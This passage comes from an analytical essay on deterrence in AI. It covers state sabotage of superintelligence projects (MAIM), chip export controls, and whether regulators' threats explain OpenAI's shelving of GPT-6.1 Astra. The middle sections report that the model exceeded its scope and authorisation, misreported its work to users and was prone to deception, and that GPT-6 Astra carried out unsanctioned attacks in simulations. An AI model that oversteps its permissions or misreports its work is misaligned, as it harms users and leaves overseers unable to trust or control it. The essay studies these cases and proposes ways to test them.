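In one of the earliest critiques, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, published by RAND a few days after the paper appeared, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) pointed out that a state that stops its own programme loses much the same thing as a state whose programme is sabotaged, so if it will be without superintelligence either way, it may as well try to build it.

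Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose a government values sole control of superintelligence at 100, and a failed attempt would cost it 10 in wasted money. If holding back is worth 0 to it, it is indifferent when its chance of success, s, satisfies

100s = 10(1 − s)

which gives s = 1/11, or about 9%. To deter it, rivals would have to convince it that they could stop more than nine attempts in ten. The table shows how this threshold moves if a failed bid also brings wider attacks, or if restraint has some value because both sides hold back and share the benefits of safer AI. Each figure is the chance of success below which the government would hold back.

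| Cost of a failed bid | Restraint worth 0 | Restraint worth 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (the wasted project) | 9% | 45% |
| 100 (the project and wider attacks) | 50% | 70% |

If the government thinks its rival will race ahead while it waits, holding back may have a negative value. If that value is −10, the same as for a failed attempt, any chance of success is a reason to try. Rehman and colleagues had this situation in mind.

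Abecassis doubts that sabotage could be reliable enough. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can return to the last good one after an attack. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium-enrichment centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, and AI hardware may be spread across many sites and operators. In tabletop exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese teams often secretly sabotaged each other, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. He concludes that the threat would have to rest on wider punishment, which is more likely to lead to war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a promising strategy, but also expects it to slow AI progress rather than halt it permanently.

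The RAND critics thought that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja would presumably reply that hitting a few datacentres or one supply chain might be enough. They also have a more modest aim than the critics assume. They want to delay dangerous projects for some years, until states can agree on something better. That is a reasonable goal, but a delay caused by broken computers is not evidence that anyone was persuaded to hold back.

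Delaney later estimated the probability of each step in this argument. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China expected this, he gave a 60% chance that it would take action that delayed American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these estimates imply about a 25% chance of all three.

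He makes clear that the numbers are personal guesses. Most of that 25% is not deterrence in the strict sense, because his second step requires China to carry out successful attacks, and by then the United States has already raced and been harmed. He mentions the purer case, in which Washington never races because it expects the attacks and knows it would give in, but he doesn't estimate it separately.

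### Who would notice?

Before a state can punish or sabotage a forbidden project, it has to find one. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, that counting chips and datacentres is a poor way to find such projects, because better algorithms also matter and are much harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model built with far less money and infrastructure than leading American models. Senior American officials said they were surprised.

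Arnold worried about missed projects and false alarms. False alarms can be common even when intelligence is good. Suppose there are 200 large AI projects, of which 10 are real bids for dominance. If spies identify 90% of the real bids and wrongly suspect 10% of the others, they will report 9 real bids and 19 harmless projects. About two-thirds of any sabotage would hit developers who were doing nothing forbidden.

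This would weaken deterrence as well as risk a war, because a threat deters only if it spares those who hold back, a condition Trager and Zagorcheva set. A government that expects attacks on its datacentres whatever it does might decide to finish a recursion quickly.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, which would reduce such mistakes. Abecassis finds this circular, because states need inspections to know when to carry out the threat, and need a believable threat to get inspections. States could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to AI, but he thinks this would be unprecedented and that the targeted states would resist the blackmail.

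The critics also say there is no clear line to watch. A nuclear launch is a single event, whereas AI takes over research a little at a time, and a government could always say that the latest step was small. A recursion might also go too fast for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, and that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. Rivals can keep talking about what they would not accept, and can use an early, limited attack to show that someone has gone too far. They add that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM.

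Their last point is fair, but it doesn't make the threat more effective. Rehman and colleagues feared the result would be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watched the other with near-paranoia.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in datacentres. Both are easier to detect than a recursion, although such a rule would delay some of AI's benefits. He and others at MIRI have since proposed a treaty that would halt dangerous advances but allow today's safe uses to continue (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*).

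### Deterring the saboteurs

A country with a large AI project will try to deter others from attacking it. Karl Mueller, one of the RAND critics (and not the John Mueller who studied Faris), treats this as the main problem in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He defines preventive attacks as using force, or related means such as cyberattacks, to weaken an adversary before a possible conflict or to remove a threat altogether. Sabotage under MAIM fits that definition, so Mueller thinks states should deter the same kind of attack that Hendrycks and colleagues treat as a means of deterrence.

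Mueller's three ways to do it, protection, retaliation and reassurance, closely resemble U.S. Strategic Command's three ways to deter. Retaliation is hard to threaten against secret sabotage, as it is against anonymous cyberattacks. Protection doesn't have that problem, but a government has to pay for it in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever is still exposed. Mueller also cautions that China may not want to attack. It might prefer to let the Americans go first, then steal their results and put them to better use.

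Wildeford and Delaney think the risk of retaliation could make MAIM's threat of sabotage hard to believe. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review suggested that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders could decide that a nuclear response was a greater risk than American dominance.

The two kinds of deterrence work against each other. If fear of retaliation stops China from sabotaging American projects, the Americans have less reason to hold back. Yet after a year with no recursion and no sabotage, supporters of MAIM could say that the threat of sabotage had prevented a recursion, and Mueller's readers could say that strong defences had prevented sabotage. Or nobody may have been ready to attempt either.

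Proposals for deterrence give opposite advice about protecting AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protection that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, because rivals cannot deter a project they cannot sabotage. Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and defending AI infrastructure, along with formal promises not to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Partial protection may be worse than either approach, because, as *Against racing to AGI* warns, if cyberattacks and other sabotage stopped working, the threat would depend on missiles alone.

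James Fearon, whose work on selection effects explained why strong threats can have a poor record, doubts that either side needs to go so far. In another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that even very advanced AI would not let a country safely disarm a nuclear rival, which could use decoys, keep its command systems off networks and find other ways to deliver its weapons. Leaders who agree with him will find a rival's lead in AI less frightening and be less willing to start a war over it, so a threat to do so would be harder to believe. As Mueller says, this depends on what leaders believe, and they could be wrong in either direction.

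### Export controls on chips

Governments also use export controls to keep advanced AI chips from certain buyers. Hendrycks and colleagues don't count these controls as deterrence. They write that MAIM "constrains the intent of superpowers", whereas chip controls belong to *nonproliferation*, which limits what terrorists and other rogue actors can do. This distinction is close to the one Glenn Snyder drew between deterrence and defence.

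When a government uses the same controls against a great power, whether they deter depends on the developer. If a project needs 50,000 advanced chips, a company that has 10,000 and can't buy more can't carry it out, however much it wants to. Another company has all 50,000 but decides not to start, because it expects that it couldn't replace or add to them and would fall behind before the work paid off. The controls have deterred this second company by denial.

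A third company could get the chips from a smuggler, but fear of prosecution deters it from doing so, and it therefore lacks the means for the project. A fourth might look for methods that need fewer chips. DeepSeek's R1 showed that such methods can achieve a lot, so a company short of chips may still make progress.

A standing ban also lacks the offer that usually goes with a deterrent threat, because the buyer can't get the chips by behaving well. If a government instead promised to sell chips to countries that stayed out of a recursion and to cut off any that began one, the controls would give those countries a reason to hold back.

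NIPP judges that China is behind in hardware, so incapacity is the simpler explanation of any shortfall for the country as a whole. Researchers could test this if a government announced that it would relax its controls in a year. Companies that had been deterred by denial could start large projects soon after the announcement, using chips they already owned, because they could count on getting more. Companies that were short of chips would have to wait for deliveries.

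## How could anyone tell that an AI developer had been deterred?

Those four chip buyers are invented, but real companies also hold back AI models, usually with a stated reason. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), a Reuters story carried by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, reports that researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. Eight weeks earlier, European regulators had gained the power to fine AI developers, and OpenAI also faced legal trouble in the United States. A supporter of tougher rules could say the threat of punishment had worked.

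OpenAI met the first three conditions for deterrence more clearly than Iyman Faris did. It had the model and had planned the release, and there is no public sign that a government ordered it to stop. It is unclear whether OpenAI held back because of what it expected regulators or courts to do.

The rival explanations from terrorism also apply to AI developers. A company that cancels a release because the model fails the company's own standards, or postpones it because another month would suit it better, has changed its intent. If its engineers can't get the model to work, it lacks the means. A government blocking the release counts as disruption.

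### What developers have to fear

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that make general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

An invented example suggests that a large developer should worry more about losing the EU market than about a fine. Suppose a company has a turnover of €20 billion, a quarter of it from the EU, and expects a new model to bring in an extra €1 billion. The largest possible fine is €600 million, so even if the fine were certain, it would not outweigh the gain. Losing the EU market for a year would cost €5 billion in sales, so a chance of more than one in five of that happening would outweigh the gain.

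The US Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible breaches of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in October that the investigation had begun that summer. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and the attorneys general of eight states sued it on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press, they allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not.

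Politicians can also threaten new laws. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), a news article on a US congressman's website, described lawmakers stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August, after security incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A company might slow down to make such a law seem unnecessary, but that would be deterrence only if lawmakers had made clear that restraint would satisfy them.

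### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that she also criticised how it reported its work to users. Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), in the magazine Transformer, adds that the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones.

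OpenAI had already slowed down that summer at some expense. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The company's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring system added about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitored. The company said it slowed down mainly because its models had been involved in a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and because early tests suggested that the first Astra model might have "critical" hacking abilities.

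A company that acts on a standard it wrote long before regulators threatened it is probably not acting out of fear of them. But the standard that GPT-6.1, the model OpenAI is slowing down, failed to meet may have been only weeks old, and concern about regulators could have helped to raise it. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, dates from 2023, as The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* notes. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, reached the framework's top level for hacking, and OpenAI still released it on 3 September after strengthening its protections. GPT-6.1 fell short on alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In August OpenAI had written that it now required stronger evidence of alignment and needed an approach that went beyond the framework.

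The released model, GPT-6 Astra, had similar faults. On the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Either GPT-6.1 was much worse or OpenAI had become stricter since 3 September. OpenAI could help outsiders tell which by publishing GPT-6.1's results on the tests that its *Safety overview* (2026) describes for GPT-6 Astra.

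#### Was it fear of the law?

The timing allows for deterrence, since the EU's new powers, the Florida lawsuit and the start of the FTC investigation all came before the decision. The eight-state lawsuit came afterwards, so it could have influenced OpenAI only if the company expected it. But the state lawsuits are about what ChatGPT says to people, including children and users with delusions. A threat to punish that kind of harm gives a company little reason to worry about an agent that exceeds its instructions, which was the subject of Jain's complaint.

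OpenAI did not mention any law or regulator when it explained the August pause. This is weak evidence that fear of punishment played no part, because a company that feared a fine would have little reason to say so.

Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic is more useful. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some work days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it to carry on. Both companies sell in Europe, both were preparing to sell shares to the public, and both had disclosed security incidents. If a shared threat had been the main cause, both should have slowed down. The difference suggests a cause particular to OpenAI, such as its test results, although OpenAI may also have thought it was more exposed to lawsuits.

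#### A faulty product or a convenient delay?

An agent that does more than its user asked and then gives a misleading account of what it did is unsafe and hard to sell, and it is a legal risk if it breaks into somebody's computer. Jain's safety team, the sales staff and the lawyers could all have wanted to stop the release after reading the same test results, so we can't tell from the results whose opinion decided it.

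OpenAI said it would keep the same underlying model and work on its faults, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. We would expect this if OpenAI was trying to fix a defect, whether the defect worried its engineers or its lawyers. It is evidence against the idea that OpenAI was afraid to release any powerful model.

Commercial timing explains less of the decision to cancel. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra and two other models that same month, so it could skip an update. But the news came out a day before its annual developer conference, an awkward time to have one product fewer. Jackson reports that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. He also anticipated the objection that OpenAI was only trying to make its technology sound powerful, and replied that investors had been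 reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

Fear of losing customers after a scandal may also have mattered. That would not be deterrence in the strict sense, because customers who leave a bad product are not carrying out a regulator's threat. Companies often have several such reasons at once. When OpenAI shelved an erotic chatbot in March 2026, Business Today (2026) relayed a report that staff and investors had objected and that the company wanted to concentrate on its main products.

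Better evidence could separate the explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence from inside the company | What would probably happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Its own standards | A written standard older than the test results, and scores that fall below it | The model comes out once it passes, whatever regulators are doing |
| Fear of regulators or lawsuits | Legal advice from before the decision that weighs fines or liability | The model comes out first where the legal risk is lower, or after a case ends |
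| Technical trouble | Complaints from customers in trials, and engineers' lists of faults | The same faults also delay uses that carry no legal risk |
| Commercial timing | Sales forecasts and plans built around rivals' launches | The model comes out when the market suits, with its scores unchanged |

Judging by the public record, OpenAI's main reason was most likely the one it stated. That reason fits the costly pauses in August, the awkward timing and the later release of a revised model. Fear of legal consequences may have helped raise the standard, but nobody has produced a document or a witness to show that it did.

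### The cryptography findings

In the second case a government did ask for restraint. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI had each discovered that some of the cryptography that secures the internet is weaker than people had thought. In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked both companies to pause this research. Any further work would go to a small team coordinating with the agency.

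The companies answered with a joint statement on 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026) among others. They said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. The statement announced no pause in research.

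The government wanted to prevent two acts: publishing the methods and continuing the research. The companies did hold back from publishing, but they would probably have done so even if the government had not asked. People who find a security flaw customarily give others time to fix it before they explain how it works. Anthropic and OpenAI also depend on the vulnerable cryptography, and plan to finish moving their systems to newer standards in the first half of 2027.

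The government's reported wishes about the research differed from the companies' interests. The companies defended their testing by saying it gave defenders time to act, and they announced no pause. If they were mainly afraid of what the government might do to them, we would expect them to give way here as well. They may have paused privately, though. The government had a say in what they disclosed, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the companies and the Trump administration coordinating their public statements to calm fears about encryption. The joint statement is therefore not independent evidence of how the companies responded.

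Even if both companies did what the NSA asked, they were responding to a request rather than a threat. A company that the government persuades has been influenced but not deterred. The government was also investigating both companies through the FTC, so its requests may have carried an implied threat, but there is no evidence that the investigations and the requests were linked.

The summer of 2027 will offer a partial test. If the companies kept quiet to protect their own systems and other people's, they should become more willing to publish as the vulnerable systems disappear. If they still refuse after nearly everyone has moved off them, and people inside the companies report warnings from officials, there will be better evidence that they were deterred.

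### Has any legal threat changed a developer's conduct?

The clearest candidate is Character.AI, a smaller company whose users chat with invented characters. It faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors, and in October 2025 it announced that it would stop under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters, citing questions from regulators among its reasons. It could have continued the service and had wanted to, since it had been running it for years. Bad publicity or remorse could have had the same effect, but it is hard to believe that the legal pressure made no difference.

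Meta was more explicit in July 2024, when it said that European regulation was unpredictable and that it would therefore not release a forthcoming model, which handled images as well as text, in the EU. It still planned to release the model elsewhere, so neither technical problems nor general doubts about releasing it can explain the decision. But Meta was also campaigning against European rules, which gave it a motive to exaggerate their effect. A company that wants credit for acting on principle has a motive to play down the effect of rules.

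Anthropic has said that the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. This is a forecast, and companies about to sell shares have to warn investors about what might go wrong. The warning shows that Anthropic takes the investigation seriously, but not that it has changed a model because of it.

### What deters other companies?

Companies ought to be easier to deter than terrorists, because they have addresses and bank accounts and employ people to estimate risks. Deterrence is also easier to measure in companies. A fined company usually stays in business, so if it breaks fewer rules afterwards, incapacitation is not the reason.

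The results are nonetheless modest. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Sally Simpson and colleagues, 2014), a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, examined studies of new laws, punishments, inspections and other regulatory work. It found little evidence that laws or punishments alone deterred companies. Inspections had mixed results, but seemed more promising when regulators also advised and cooperated with the industry. Combining several measures had the most consistent effects. Natalie Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a 2016 article based on this work.

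That is useful to a regulator, but a study of measures used together can't show how much of the effect comes from fear of punishment. Advice may simply teach a company how to obey a rule it never meant to break.

*Regulation by Shaming* (2020), a later study by the economist Matthew Johnson, isolates one threat much better. From 2009, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a set amount. Johnson compared workplaces near employers penalized just above that amount with workplaces near those penalized just below it. The two groups of penalized employers had committed similar violations, but only the first got press releases. Nearby workplaces in the same industry broke fewer rules after a press release. Johnson estimated that the agency would need 210 extra inspections to achieve the same effect as one press release.

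The neighbours had not been punished, so this is general deterrence, which researchers can rarely observe. They may have feared an inspection, bad publicity or both. The finding suggests that AI regulators should publicise their penalties, but workplace safety has clear rules, many thousands of employers and decades of inspections. AI developers don't yet have a long record of fines from which to judge what a release might cost them.

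A company is also made up of many people. The shareholders bear the cost of a fine, while the manager who approved an early launch may already have collected a bonus. So a threat can be large enough to deter the company as a whole and still not deter the person who decides.

### Why developers are easier to study than terrorists, and why they are harder

Researchers know who the leading developers are, and the developers publish policies that outsiders can compare with their later conduct. On the day it confirmed the shelving, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. If OpenAI now continues such a run without that documentation, outsiders will have grounds to doubt that its standards govern its decisions.

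Employees sometimes speak out, and legal cases can reveal private messages. The FTC reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about safety incidents and safeguards. An email from before the shelving in which a lawyer warned of European fines would be much better evidence than any press statement. But companies expect subpoenas, so their employees may avoid writing such warnings down or may send them through lawyers to keep them confidential.

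Insiders can also disagree about simple facts. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI said the team, which assessed catastrophic risks, still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

The small number of companies is a bigger obstacle. Suppose a rule covers three developers and exempts three others, and all three covered companies then slow down more than any of the exempt ones. There are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six, so this result would occur by chance one time in 20. With five companies on each side, it would occur one time in 252, but there are hardly ten companies at the frontier.

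Outsiders also lack a baseline, because they don't know how many models each company trains and abandons in an ordinary year. If OpenAI normally drops one in five, shelving GPT-6.1 needs no special explanation. A project that managers never started for fear of the law may not even have a name. The cases that do become public are probably unusual, because a company has more reason to announce a decision that makes it look responsible than one that makes it look incompetent.

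### A fair test

The EU's AI Act offers something close to Johnson's cut-off. As adopted in 2024, it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and it places extra duties on the developer. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2026. Researchers can use the year between the two dates to separate the effect of the duties from the effect of the threat of fines. If companies delay releases because the paperwork takes time, the delays should appear in 2025, with more in 2026 if companies fear fines.

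The outcome to measure is how many days after its first launch elsewhere a model reaches the EU. Comparing a model with itself in this way removes most of the rival explanations, since a model that is badly aligned or doesn't work has the same faults in Boston as in Berlin. The effect of the threat is then

(change above the line) − (change below the line)

With invented figures:

| Models | Average EU delay, Aug 2025 to July 2026 | Average EU delay, after Aug 2026 | Change |
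|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the line | 20 days | 50 days | +30 |
| Just below the line | 15 days | 25 days | +10 |

The estimated effect is 20 days. Subtracting the figure for models below the threshold removes the effect of anything that delayed all European launches, such as a new data protection ruling. The researchers should publish their outcome measure and their definition of "just above" before they look at the data. They should also leave out models already on sale in August 2025, because those have until August 2027 to comply.

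Companies could spoil the comparison by keeping the computing used to train their models just below the threshold. A cluster of models there would be good evidence that the rule affects behaviour, much as a rise in hotel bombings is evidence that embassy guards affect terrorists' choice of targets, but the models on either side of the threshold would no longer be alike. Companies may also have started to change in 2025 because they knew the fines were coming, which would make the effect look too small. Developers don't always publish how much computing they used, so the researchers would need the Commission's help to work out which side of the threshold some models fall on.

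The test also misses a company that responds to a European threat by making its model safer everywhere, since the model would then reach Europe on time. The largest developers' best models are far above the line, so a result from models close to the line might not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic.

Counting abandoned models would come closer to answering the question about GPT-6.1, but it would require many models. Suppose the share of models that companies withhold rose from 10% to 25%. A simple comparison would need about 100 models from before the change and 100 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The frontier companies won't produce that many in a year.

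For those companies, a sealed record would be more useful. Each developer would register every large model with an independent auditor when training starts, along with the planned release date and the test scores required for release. If it later held the model back, it would have to record its reasons that same week, including any legal advice. The auditor would keep the entry closed for, say, three years. The registered plan would supply the missing baseline, and the reasons would have been written before anyone knew how the decision would look. The auditor could also check those reasons against later conduct. If a company blamed a failed test and then released a model with the same score once a regulator had dropped its case, the test was not the whole reason.
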